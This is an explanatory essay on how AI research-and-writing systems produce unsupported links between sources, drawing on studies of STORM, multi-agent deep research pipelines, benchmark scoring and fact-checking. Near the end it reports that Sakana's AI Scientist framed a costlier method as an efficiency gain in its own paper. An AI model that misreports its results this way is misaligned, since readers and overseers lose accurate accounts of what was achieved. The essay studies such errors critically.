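Attributing any of these links to someone can make it more convincing. According to Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, newer chatbots that search the web may attach their own superficial comments to named sources. The guide gives the example "Roger Ebert highlighted the lasting influence", which a chatbot may write whether or not the film critic wrote anything similar. The comment then looks like a report of Ebert's opinion, and only something he wrote or said can support it.

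Chatbots also exaggerate how many people hold an opinion. In July 2025, an article on the BRICS group of countries stated that a reference to cross-border terrorism was "widely interpreted as aimed at Islamabad". The article attributed this to "Indian sources" and cited one Indian newspaper report. One report can show that its writer read the reference that way, but it can support "widely" only if it describes the reactions of many observers.

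People make similar mistakes. Liu, Zhou and colleagues found a paper that used three focus groups, "a number recommended in recently published studies". One of those studies was a review of 220 papers, which had used between 1 and 96 groups, with a median of 5. The review described what other researchers did and recommended no number. The team behind that review later examined 205 articles that referred to it and found that 50.7% had misrepresented descriptive information as a recommendation.

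Errors of attribution can be very hard to see. Huang and colleagues created one for a test by swapping two names in a report on antibiotic resistance in soil. The original sentence credited one study with a finding about how resistance genes spread and another with a finding about how long they persist. After the swap, both studies were still relevant and the sentence still contained both findings, but it credited each finding to the wrong study.

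*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) uses the broader term "synthesis failures" for fluent statements with apparently valid citations that do not support them. It cites an earlier audit, DeepTRACE, which found citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across deep research systems. Those figures cover failed citations in general, so they don't measure how often a system credits a source with an analysis the source doesn't contain.

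### Earlier typologies of errors

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) defines a "discourse link error" as a mistake in how an automatic summary connects statements, such as a wrong order of events or a false cause. According to the source text in the paper's example, scientists had to sequence the DNA of Ebola, identify possible vaccines and finally show successful clinical trials. In the faulty summary, they had to "show successful human trials, then sequence the DNA of the virus". Both steps come from the source, but the summary reverses their order.

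Three paid annotators judged every sentence of 2,250 machine-written summaries of news articles. They saw the whole summary each time, so they could catch errors spanning several sentences. Of the summaries with factual errors, about 3% had a discourse link error. The share was 9% for the system with the most such errors and 4% for BART, one of the most accurate systems in the study.

These figures are low partly because the texts were short. The summaries in one of the two collections averaged three sentences, and the 1,000 summaries in the other had only one sentence each, which left almost no room for a bad link between statements. *FRSUM* (2022) later moved discourse link errors into an "other" category because they seldom appeared in summaries. A long report that combines dozens of sources has far more opportunities for these errors.

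By 2024, a different error had become prominent. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) calls it "circumstantial inference", a conclusion that has only indirect evidence in the conversation. The paper examines summaries that GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca, wrote of everyday conversations. In one conversation, Greg has to work late and asks Betsy to pick up Johnny, and Betsy replies that Tuesdays are Greg's days at the kindergarten. GPT-4 called Johnny "their son", although neither speaker had said so. In another, Cameron addresses Peyton as "Honey", and a summary described Peyton as "their daughter".

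Circumstantial inferences made up about 38% of the errors in summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca, compared with 1% for BART. These figures are shares of each group's errors, so the newer models did not necessarily make such inferences 38 times as often. Logical errors fell from more than half of the older models' errors to 17% of the newer models', so part of the contrast comes from a decline in other mistakes. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an error of any kind.

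Ferracane and colleagues do not think every such inference is a fault. Speakers leave out what both of them already know, so a summary may need to fill the gap. The guess about Johnny seems fairly safe, while "Honey" could just as well be a word for a partner. The researchers also point out that inferring diabetes from a doctor and patient's conversation about blood sugar has more serious consequences than guessing at a family relationship. Circumstantial inference is close to overspeculation but does not exactly match any of the six forms.

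Ramnath and colleagues separate two related errors. "Wrong linking" joins real items incorrectly, as when "roasted beets and potato salad" becomes "roasted potato and beet salad". "Extrinsic context" adds an outside explanation, such as the hunger in the steak example. They examined 192 summaries, written by Meta's Llama 3.3, of conversations between people and AI assistants. Most types of hallucination in their scheme each appeared in roughly 15–30% of the summaries. The conversations and categories differ from those in the earlier studies, so these figures are not evidence that bad links became more common between 2021 and 2026.

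### What the wording can reveal

Claims of significance are the easiest form to spot without opening a source, especially when they follow a bare date or population figure. Explicit causal claims are also easy to find, since phrases like "because" and "led to" mark them. But a reader can't tell from the wording alone whether either kind of claim has support. For example, a historian may well have called the founding of the Catalan institute a turning point.

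A comparison from an unrelated field may look odd enough to make a reader suspicious, and the cited page's title alone may confirm that the page is irrelevant. General statements about particular cases usually look less suspicious, and the reader has to open the source to see whether it covers the subject at all. When only the order of two sentences suggests a cause, the reader must notice the suggestion and then look for a source that explains how the events are related.

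Unsupported analysis is hardest to notice when it is credited to a source, because a named author normally makes a statement more trustworthy. *ScientistCrew* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents that write and check scientific papers, includes a test with such errors. The researchers planted a sentence about robust loss functions that cited a paper on a different technique, loss correction. They also made claims go beyond the paper's own evidence, for example by describing a mechanism as confirmed when nobody had measured it. They left all the numbers unchanged, so checking them would not have revealed the errors.

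One AI agent checked the citations and another checked the claims. In three repetitions, they caught every planted error and raised two false alarms, both on untouched claims. These claims described a mechanism that the paper argued for but had not measured, so a careful human reader might have questioned them too. The result is encouraging, but the researchers had planted clear errors, and links in ordinary reports can be more ambiguous.

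It can be difficult to identify exactly what is wrong with a citation, even with the source open. Liu, Zhou and colleagues gave eight language models 1,453 citations with the relevant source passages and asked them to sort the citations into correct ones and nine types of error. The researchers scored each category with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. With step-by-step reasoning, the models scored 0.92–0.99 on citations whose source contained no support, but only 0.19–0.43 on claims that the source partly supported. They scored 0.17–0.52 on general findings that the citing text had made too specific, which is the category closest to the Lahaina sentence.

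The models could usually tell correct citations from incorrect ones, with average F1 scores of about 0.9 or higher across the two classes, but they often chose the wrong explanation for an error. Annotators had created the errors deliberately, and only 25 citations were examples of partial support, so the scores may not carry over to naturally occurring mistakes. A wrong explanation can lead to a bad correction. For example, an editor who believes that a source is irrelevant may delete a sentence that needed only a narrower claim.

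## When joining sources is legitimate

One could object that a ban on new links between sources would reduce a report to a list of facts. People who ask for a report usually want to know what conclusions the facts support together. If nobody has published an answer to their question, any answer will contain a link that no source makes.

The objection shows that a total ban on new links would be wrong. Writers could not fully obey one anyway, because even the order of two facts can imply a connection. But a link that no single source states is unsupported only if the sources together fail to establish it. This doesn't settle how much support such a link needs or how a writer should word it, and Wikipedia editors, researchers and AI developers approach these questions differently.

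### Wikipedia's rule against synthesis

Wikipedia's standard is the strictest. Under its no original research policy, as it stood in April 2024, editors may not join statement A from one source to statement B from another to imply a conclusion C that neither source mentions. They may write "A and B, therefore C" only if a reliable source has published the same argument about the article's subject.

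The policy illustrates this with two versions of a sentence about the United Nations that use the same facts. Both begin with its stated aim of maintaining international peace and security. One continues, "but since its creation there have been 160 wars throughout the world", which implies that the UN has failed. The other continues, "and since its creation there have been only 160 wars throughout the world", which implies that it has succeeded. Either conclusion would need a source that addresses how many wars there would have been without the UN, which a count of wars cannot show.

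The rule also excludes arguments that may be sound. In another of the policy's examples, based on a real article, Smith accuses Jones of plagiarism for copying references from another author's book. Jones replies that scholars may use other people's books to find references. Editors can report both statements because each comes from a source about the dispute. They can't compare Jones's conduct with the definition of plagiarism in a Harvard writing manual, because that would imply their own conclusion that Jones did not plagiarize. They would need a published source that makes the same point about this dispute. Applying the manual to Jones is a fact-to-topic link, like the one in the Lahaina sentence but better justified.

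Editors may make routine calculations, such as adding numbers, converting units or working out someone's age, if they agree that the result is correct and "a meaningful reflection of the sources". The second condition matters because correct arithmetic can still mislead. The answer to one of the benchmark questions described earlier was 337 years, the time between the completion of a tower in Oxford and a designer's graduation. Including this figure in an article on Penguin would imply that the interval was significant. Under the policy, editors also should not compare statistics from sources that use different methods, even when the calculation is simple.

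Wikipedia's page on combining sources explicitly accepts some forms of synthesis. It would allow a compound statement such as the one about the two health benefits of cycling, even though no single source contains all of it.

The policy restricts where people publish new conclusions but does not treat synthesis as a fault in itself. Wikipedia depends on synthesis, because it relies mainly on secondary sources, such as review articles, that analyse and combine facts from elsewhere. The restriction makes sense for an encyclopedia that anyone can edit, because readers usually can't tell whether an editor was qualified to draw a conclusion.

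### New hypotheses in research

Researchers can publish a link that nobody has made before if they present it as a hypothesis and show their reasoning. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, did this in the 1980s when he proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which small blood vessels, usually in the fingers and toes, narrow too much in the cold. He drew on 25 articles about how fish oil in the diet changes the blood and 34 about how similar changes might help people with Raynaud's. No citations or other bibliographic clues connected the two sets.

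The argument had three steps:

1. Fish oil causes certain changes in the blood.
2. Similar changes might ease Raynaud's syndrome.
3. Fish oil might therefore ease Raynaud's syndrome.

According to Swanson, nobody had previously proposed the third step. He published the medical argument in 1986 and a study of the two literatures in 1987.

A Wikipedia editor who did the same would break the rule against synthesis. The conclusion was also far from certain, since fish oil might, for example, change the blood too little to help or cause another effect that cancelled the benefit. In 1986, "Fish oil eases Raynaud's syndrome" would have been an unsupported link. The articles did support the weaker claims that fish oil might ease the syndrome and that doctors had a reason to test it.

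Researchers at Albany Medical College later reported a controlled trial with 32 patients. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), which appears to be a fuller account of the same trial, describes how the researchers randomly assigned patients to fish oil or an olive-oil placebo. Neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was receiving which. In the conclusion that Swanson quotes, the Albany team wrote only that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure and delay the onset of vasospasm" (sudden narrowing of the blood vessels), even though they had run a randomised trial.

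Swanson took the result as support for his broader idea that separate but logically related literatures are "potential sources of new knowledge". One success shows that such a link can be worth testing, but it doesn't show how often these hypotheses are right. The result also doesn't confirm the middle step of his argument, because fish oil could help in some other way. The 1989 paper's statement of purpose mentions a favourable response of the blood vessels to a shortage of blood, "among other effects".

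"Researchers later tested the idea" is a safer description than "Swanson's paper led to the trial." The dates fit, but the statement of purpose does not mention Swanson, and his own use of the result as evidence doesn't show that he prompted the study.

### What AI developers ask of their models

People use the same language models to write encyclopedia articles and to brainstorm speculative ideas, so AI developers need rules that work for both. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They write that Claude should never try to create false impressions, including through "technically true statements, deceptive framing, selective emphasis, misleading implicature". An implicature is something a sentence implies without stating, as when the first version of the sentence about 160 wars implied that the UN had failed.

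The rule is about attempts to mislead, though its wording seems to describe unsupported links exactly. Askell and Carlsmith define deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that a person hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. A model that joins two facts because they seem to belong together may not be attempting to create a false belief.

Anthropic's requirement that Claude be "calibrated" applies better to such mistakes. Claude should base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, and should not convey more or less confidence than it has. Both parts are necessary, because a model that was confident for a bad reason could report its confidence accurately and still produce an unsupported link.

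The constitution's honesty rules cover sincere assertions, which present a claim as true, but not performative ones, which both sides know don't directly express the speaker's views. So if someone asks Claude to brainstorm why a museum's attendance rose, it can suggest explanations it doesn't believe. Readers of a research report normally take its causal claims as sincere, so a model can't excuse an unsupported link there as brainstorming.

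OpenAI's equivalent document is its Model Spec. OpenAI introduced the current version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency now mean being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz found the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one, so the more detailed wording of the October 2025 version is probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach, though individual passages may have changed.

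In that version, OpenAI (2025) told models that by default they should not mislead people, and it named two ways of misleading them: making "intentionally untrue statements" and "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". Two true statements that together imply something false don't fit the first description, but they could fit the second if the model knew that no source connected them and deliberately left this out.

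Under a separate rule in the same version, models should avoid reasoning mistakes that can lead to "invalid conclusions despite beginning from correct assumptions", regardless of intent. This is the closest of these rules to a ban on unsupported links.

OpenAI also gave an example of an uncertain explanation, in which a user asks why Acme Company wants to acquire XYZ Corporation. In the recommended answer, the model gives the reasons found in reports, adds others that "might also" apply, and notes that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI rejected an answer that simply asserted a reason and another that called the matter speculation and offered no explanation. Askell and Carlsmith similarly count deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or placate people, as a breach of honesty.

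Sometimes the user supplies the unsupported link, for example by asking why free entry raised a museum's attendance when nobody has shown that it did. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update to the Model Spec that clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises".

All these rules describe intended behaviour. Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always follow them.

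### Three levels of support

A writer can use these standards to sort new links by how strongly the sources support them. Let L be the link, E the evidence in all the relevant sources, and P(L | E) the probability that L is correct given E.

- The sources jointly entail L if P(L | E) is close to 1, so that anyone who accepts them should accept the link.
- They make L probable if P(L | E) is clearly above one half but some real doubt remains.
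- They only suggest L if they give a reason to consider it but leave P(L | E) low or impossible to estimate.

Writers can rarely calculate these probabilities, but they can list what they must add to the sources to infer the link. If they need only arithmetic, the meaning of words or undisputed general knowledge, the sources entail the link. If they need a further assumption and have good evidence for it, the link is probable. If the assumption is itself a guess, the sources only suggest the link.

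The table applies this to the dates of American independence and to the museum that dropped its entry fee. The survey in the second row is an additional, invented source.

| Support | Suitable wording in an analysis | Acceptable on Wikipedia? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entailed | "The treaty came seven years after the declaration." | Yes, as a routine calculation |
| Probable | "Free entry probably explains much of the rise, since most new visitors in a survey gave it as their reason for coming." | Only if a reliable source draws this conclusion |
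| Only suggested | "Free entry may have contributed, but neither news story examines the cause." | Only if a reliable source makes the suggestion |

Without the survey, the level of support depends on information that the two news stories do not contain. Suppose a writer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that free entry would raise attendance by 30%. If it would not, attendance might still rise that much for another reason, such as a popular exhibition. Let q be the probability of that. Once the writer learns that attendance did rise by 30%, Bayes' rule gives the probability that free entry was responsible:

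P(L | E) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8q)

If q is 10%, the result is about 71% and the link is probable, but if q is 30%, the result is about 45% and the link is not probable. Neither story indicates what q is, so the writer should use the weaker wording.

### The same link in an encyclopedia and an analysis

How much support a link needs also depends on what happens if it is wrong. The 2025 Model Spec ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. By this ranking, a hedged link is better than no answer if it is right and worse if it is wrong.

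OpenAI gives only the order, but a simple calculation shows what follows from it. Let p be the probability that the link is correct, g the benefit of including it if it is, and h the harm if it is not. Including it is worthwhile on average if the expected benefit, pg, exceeds the expected harm, (1 − p)h. This means that

p > h / (g + h)

If the benefit of a correct link equals the harm of a wrong one, the probability p that the link is correct has to exceed 50%. If the harm is four times the benefit, p has to exceed 80%. A link with a 71% chance of being correct would meet only the first threshold.

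The harm is likely to be greater in an encyclopedia than in a commissioned analysis. Encyclopedia readers expect established knowledge and may overlook a "probably", and other writers may drop the word when they repeat the claim. Someone who commissions an analysis has asked for a judgement and can question the reasoning behind it.

The editor who objected to linking Typhoon Hinnamnor to climate change was applying the encyclopedia's standard. An insurance analyst could cite the same general research as a reason to suspect that warming had affected the storm, but would need to add that only a study of this typhoon could show whether it had.

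Publishing a link can also make it acceptable to Wikipedia, even if the evidence has not changed. Once Swanson had published his hypothesis, an encyclopedia could in principle report it as his, although the 59 articles on fish oil, blood and Raynaud's syndrome were the same as before. Wikipedia does, however, have higher sourcing standards for medical claims.

A deep research report often combines background with analysis, so readers need to be able to tell them apart. Technical formats can record the basis of each inference, but ordinary wording and careful placement of citations help even without them. For example, a citation at the end of "Free entry probably raised attendance" suggests that the conclusion comes from the cited story. The writer can instead cite one story for the end of the entry fee and the other for the attendance figures, then give the inference in a separate sentence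 that begins "Neither story gives a reason for the rise, but".

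## How a research-and-writing system produces the links

To cite the two museum stories properly, a writer has to know which facts each story contains and which it leaves out. The model that writes the final text often lacks this information. In earlier steps, the system has chosen the questions, selected the pages and sometimes summarised them, and the model works from the results. Unsupported links can enter at several of these steps, though the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

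### From a subject to an article in STORM

STORM is a fairly simple example of the process. It first prompts a model to list subjects related to the new one, then collects the tables of contents of their Wikipedia articles. The model uses these to choose five perspectives on the new subject. An event planner, for example, might ask about transport and the budget for the opening ceremony of the 2022 Winter Olympics. STORM adds a sixth perspective to cover basic facts.

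For each perspective, the model simulates a conversation between a Wikipedia writer and an expert. The writer asks up to five questions, so the six conversations can produce up to 30 questions. To answer each one, the model writes search queries, and a filter removes results that are untrustworthy under Wikipedia's guidelines. The model then writes a reply from the remaining results. The pages used in all the replies form the collection of about 100 sources.

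The model first drafts the outline's headings from its own knowledge, given only the subject's name, and then revises them using the conversations. It is instructed to make the outline more comprehensive, but not to remove headings that lack sources. A heading can therefore remain even if the collection contains little about it.

The whole collection is usually too long for one prompt, so STORM selects documents for each section separately. It writes the sections in parallel, so it can't use the contents of one when writing another. The model then deletes repeated material from the combined text and adds a summary at the top.

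Because the perspectives come from articles on other subjects, some questions may not suit the new subject. If articles on earlier storms discuss climate change, the model may ask how climate change affected the latest storm. When no page covers that question, the search can still return general pages about climate, and the model may apply their content to the storm. This could explain the complaint about the article on Typhoon Hinnamnor, but Shao and colleagues do not trace the source of that article's material.

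The only article printed in full in the STORM paper, about Foo Fighters drummer Taylor Hawkins, contains a doubtful link that the later steps left in place. The section on his early life describes his work with the singer Alanis Morissette and adds, without a citation, that this "marked the beginning of his professional career". But according to the section on his career, he had drummed for another singer, Sass Jordan, before he joined Morissette's band. The summary at the top still repeats that his career started with Morissette.

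The section on his career contains both versions, each citing different sources, so parallel writing can't be the whole explanation. The mistake may also come from one of the cited pages. Either way, the model's input included both conflicting statements when it removed repetition and wrote the summary, and it left both unchanged.

### Why a similar passage can be irrelevant

STORM selects the documents for a section with Sentence-BERT, a program that turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers). Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For a query with vector q and a document with vector d, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

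cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

A value close to 1 means that the two texts are very similar, not that the document supports what the model is about to write. *From Fluent to Verifiable* gives the example of a search for "Treatment X reduces symptom Y". The search returns papers that mention the treatment and the symptom, whether they show that the treatment works, show that it doesn't, or study something else. The names of the treatment and the symptom mostly determine the score, while "reduces", the part of the claim that needs support, has little influence.

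The same paper describes a case from ChemCrow, a system that plans chemical syntheses. ChemCrow's plans were correct, but it credited the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials. Those papers probably looked like good matches because they covered similar chemistry.

In STORM, the query consists of the headings of a section and its subsections. If the Lahaina article had a heading such as "Religion", the page titled "Religion, Beliefs & Spirituality" would have matched it closely without mentioning the town. The model would then have had to write about religion in Lahaina from a page about Hawaii. Shao and colleagues do not report the heading or the similarity scores, so this explanation is likely but not established.

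### What irrelevant passages do to a model's answers

Experiments on short questions show that irrelevant passages can change what a model writes even when it also has the right one. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, first measured how strongly a single passage misleads a model. They gave the model a question and a passage that did not contain the answer, and told it to decline if the passage was no help. For a question q and a passage p, the distracting effect is

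D(q, p) = 1 − P(the model declines | q, p)

A passage with a score of 0.9 therefore has a 90% chance of drawing an answer that it cannot support.

Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results had higher distraction scores than those further down. Re-ranking the best results with a second model, as many search systems do, made the irrelevant passages near the top even more distracting. This is probably because a passage that misleads a good search system also tends to mislead the model that reads it. Better search should bring in more relevant passages, but the irrelevant ones that remain may do more harm.

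Amiraz and colleagues then put a distracting passage next to one that contained the answer. With the right passage alone, seven open models answered about 79% to 84% of the questions correctly. Adding a strongly distracting passage, with a score above 0.8, lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 percentage points. Passages with scores below 0.2 lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4 points. Even the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, dropped from 81.1% to 75.2% accuracy with a strongly distracting passage.

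One question was which film features the song "On the Road Again". The right passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. The researchers used another model to write a distracting passage, which described a mistaken belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, whose theme of life on the road seemed to suit it. A small model, Falcon-3-3B, answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*, even though the distracting passage denied the song's connection to that film.

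However, sharing a subject with the question was not enough to make a passage harmful. Of the four types of misleading passage the researchers generated, those on a closely related topic were the least distracting, such as a passage giving the birth date of Abraham Lincoln's son when the question asked for Lincoln's. In a review of earlier work, *MUDDLE* (2026) likewise notes that the harm depends on how a passage relates to the question, and that some off-topic documents can improve answers.

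These tests show that irrelevant passages cause wrong answers. They do not show that such passages cause unsupported links, because the models did not write articles or join facts from several sources. The problem could be worse in an article, because a model writing under a heading usually has no instruction to decline, but this is a conjecture.

### Why more research can add to the problem

STORM's two main features, its perspectives and its conversations, increase the number of sources it collects. With both, it found an average of 99.83 sources per article, compared with 54.36 without the perspectives and 39.56 when the model wrote all its questions at once instead of holding conversations, although the total number of questions was the same.

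The number of possible connections grows faster than the number of sources. Among n sources there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 40 sources make 780 pairs and 100 make 4,950. A model will never consider most of these, and each section of a STORM article draws on only part of the collection. But more sources still create more opportunities for error, so more thorough research could produce more bad links even if the model's error rate per link did not rise.

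Models already had trouble combining documents in 2024. *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on summarising the information on a given topic in a set of news articles or conversations. On average, up to 75% of a summary's content was hallucinated, and hallucinations were more common towards the end.

More recently, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC varied the amount of research directly in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), limiting two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls (actions such as running a search). An AI judge then checked whether each cited page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

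| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6: facts supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

As both models did more research, the share of their citations to pages on the right topic stayed above 92%, but the cited pages supported the accompanying sentences less and less often. Misapplying related material would produce this pattern, but so would inventing details or mixing up numbers. Onweller and colleagues hypothesize that the models' attention is spread across too many passages.

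The counting method may account for part of the decline. When a citation ends a passage, the researchers' software assigns it to all the uncited sentences before it. If the models cited less often as their reports grew, more sentences would have failed even if the models used their sources the same way. The researchers also don't say how many citations each percentage is based on.

The Wikipedia editors' ratings of STORM showed no comparable drop, so the effect of wider research probably depends on the model and on how the system organises the material.

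### Three deep research systems, agent by agent

In most deep research systems, the model that writes the report doesn't read the web pages itself. Typically, a searcher finds and shortens pages, several researchers write notes from the results, and an orchestrator assigns the work and assembles the report, so an error by any of them can reach the reader.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) identified which agent makes which errors in the three open-source systems that ranked highest on a leading benchmark in May 2026: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent, and TrajectoryKit. They compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received, so an agent that accurately repeated another agent's mistake passed the check.

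An AI judge, GPT-5 mini, first set aside sentences that needed no citation. It tested each of the others in this order:

1. It looked for passages in the agent's input that supported the sentence. If they did not fully support it, the sentence was a hallucination.
2. It removed the passages that had no citation of their own. If the rest no longer supported the sentence, the agent had relied on uncited material.
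3. It checked the sentence's own citations. The sentence failed if it had none, or if its citations did not cover the passages needed to support it.

The sample came from 20 of the English tasks in the benchmark that Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *DeepResearch Bench*. The researchers took at most ten sentences per agent from each task, or roughly 200 per agent in total. To test the judge, they had two annotators classify each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settle disagreements. The judge's label matched the human label for 76% of these sentences.

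Cohen's kappa, which like Krippendorff's alpha allows for chance agreement, was 0.62. It was 0.71 between the two annotators. The judge can reveal large differences between agents, but differences of a few points mean little.

| System | What the agent wrote | Model | Share with an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-Q | Snippets from one page | Tavily search service | 3.8% |
| AI-Q | Summaries of up to three pages | Tavily search service | 62.0% |
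| AI-Q | Research notes | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% |
| AI-Q | Plan | GPT-5.2 | 22.0% |
| AI-Q | Final report | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | Snippets from one page | GPT-5 nano | 6.4% |
| MS-Agent | Summaries of one page | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% |
| MS-Agent | Research notes | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% |
| MS-Agent | Draft report | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% |
| MS-Agent | Final report | GPT-5 | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | Summaries of one page | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% |
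| TrajectoryKit | Research notes | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Final report | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% |

Agents made few errors when handling one page at a time, except in TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model. Most made far more when combining several sources. This fits the idea that combining sources causes many of the errors, but the agents also differed in other ways.

One difference is the strength of the model. AI-Q's research notes, which had the highest error rate outside TrajectoryKit, came from a much weaker model than its final reports. Hirsch and colleagues think model strength largely determines which type of error dominates, though they did not test this by swapping models. But model strength can't easily explain the gap between single pages and combined sources. In MS-Agent, the weakest model summarised single pages almost perfectly, while a stronger one made errors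 in nearly half the sentences of its notes. TrajectoryKit used the same model throughout, and its error rate still rose from 14.9% to 92.5%.

Missing citations are another complication, since an agent that summarises one page is unlikely to cite the wrong source. In AI-Q's research notes, 79% of the errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation errors, so about 56% of all the sentences tested went beyond the agent's input. The same calculation gives about 43% for MS-Agent's research notes but only 10% for AI-Q's final reports, where most errors were missing or incomplete citations.

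Even these lower figures are not rates of unsupported links, because Hirsch and colleagues count any sentence that the input does not fully support as a hallucination, which mixes bad links with invented facts. The test also skips many links. The judge's instructions require no citation for transition sentences that connect ideas or for "reasoning or inference derived from previous information". A sentence such as "Free entry therefore explains the rise" could be exempt and never reach the first step of the test.

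### How a bad link passes from one agent to the next

Later agents often treat a bad link like any other information. In one case from AI-Q, the search results covered a new US Space Force office for activities between the Earth and the Moon. They also covered an engine test for Oracle-M, a system for tracking objects in that region. The search summary said the office would share tracking data with NASA and others, and that the engine test had "confirmed" the data would go into joint databases. None of the retrieved pages mentioned these commitments, and an engine test could hardly confirm a data-sharing policy.

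The researcher agent repeated the claim about joint databases and attached the URLs of real articles about the office and the test. The orchestrator shortened the claim to "plans to integrate tracking data into shared SSA databases" (SSA is space situational awareness) and kept the citations. Neither agent had misused its input, so both passed the test. Readers saw a modest statement with several citations to articles on the right subject.

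In another case, a research note gave figures for how much large pension funds invest in infrastructure and credited them to an OECD survey. The figures had come from other documents, and the cited OECD report did not support them. The orchestrator copied the figures and the citation accurately, and it couldn't have detected the error from the note alone.

However, most errors in the final reports started with the orchestrator: 84.7% in AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent and all of them in TrajectoryKit. Improving the notes would therefore solve only part of the problem. Replacing AI-Q's notes with the original snippets raised citation recall by about five percentage points.

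### What quality scores reward

Like the DEFT failure types, the quality score in DeepResearch Bench gives developers an incentive to make their systems draw connections. For this score, called RACE, an AI judge applies four criteria:

- **Comprehensiveness:** the report covers the key areas and omits nothing important.
- **Insight:** it "deeply analyzes causes, impacts, and trends".
- **Instruction-following:** it stays on the topic and answers the question.
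- **Readability:** it has a clear structure and fluent language.

The judge weights the criteria to suit each task and grades the report alongside a reference report. If T is the report's weighted grade and R is the reference's, the final score is T / (T + R), which Du and colleagues multiply by 100. A report as good as the reference scores 50.

The insight criterion is the one that encourages links. *O-Researcher* (2026), which presents a research model trained partly by reinforcement learning, describes it as analysis "beyond simple information aggregation". But the RACE judge doesn't check whether the sources support the analysis. Du and colleagues remove citation formatting before the judge reads a report because long or complicated citations can distort the grades. *FS-Researcher* (2026) does the same. Support for individual statements counts towards a separate score, FACT.

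Systems with similar RACE scores can differ widely in how well their sources support their statements. In the original tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with web search scored 40.67 on RACE and Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro scored 40.22, but the cited pages supported 94% of Claude's cited statements and only 39% of Perplexity's. Hirsch and colleagues found that TrajectoryKit's RACE score was competitive with MS-Agent's, but its citation recall was only 7.1%, compared with 28.5% for MS-Agent and 58.7% for AI-Q.

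When Hirsch and colleagues inspected TrajectoryKit's reports, they repeatedly found invented statistics attached to sources that did not contain them, so unsupported links are not the main reason for its low recall. TrajectoryKit's result shows that a report can earn a good quality score with very poor support, but it does not show that the unsupported statements raised the score. MS-Agent's recall has a partly technical explanation, since some of its reports cited internal notes that readers could not open.

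RACE agreed with the combined preference of three experts in 71% of comparisons between two reports, while individual experts agreed with each other in 68%, so it is not unusually lenient by human standards. Developers trying to please expert readers might face much the same incentive.

Longer and more detailed reports can also contain more unsupported statements without being less accurate on average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research made about 111 supported statements per report, with a citation accuracy of 81%. Perplexity Deep Research made about 31, with an accuracy of 90%. That leaves roughly 25 unsupported statements in a typical Gemini report and three or four in a Perplexity report. Gemini also scored higher for comprehensiveness.

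Training models for insight or length may make them draw more unsupported inferences, but this remains a conjecture. The benchmark results compare finished systems that differ in many respects, so they do not isolate the effect of training. A direct test would train two copies of a model, reward only one for insight, and count the unsupported links in reports of equal length.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* argues that research agents often receive credit for completing a coherent paper even if the results contradict its aim. A project it describes shows what this incentive might produce. The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that runs experiments and writes papers about them, tried to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Its new method improved accuracy but needed more computation, and the system's paper still presented the method as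 an improvement in training efficiency, with accuracy as the main evidence. The review step in such systems checks that the results match the methods, but not that the chosen measure tests the stated aim.

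## Why checking facts one at a time misses the links

Most automatic fact-checkers split a finished report into separate facts and compare each one with a source. This splitting often removes the links between facts before the checking begins, although a fact-checker could in principle catch the unsupported ones. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) describes this "decompose-then-verify" approach as still the dominant one, especially for long texts.

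### How FActScore works

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) pioneered fact-by-fact checking in *FActScore*. They chose a unit smaller than the sentence because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in their tests mixed supported and unsupported information. Marking whole sentences right or wrong would not distinguish a sentence with one small error from one that was entirely invented.

The automatic version has three steps:

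1. A program divides the text into sentences, and a language model divides each sentence into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, the system retrieves passages from a trusted source, such as Wikipedia, and a language model judges whether the fact is true.
3. The system calculates the share of facts that passed.

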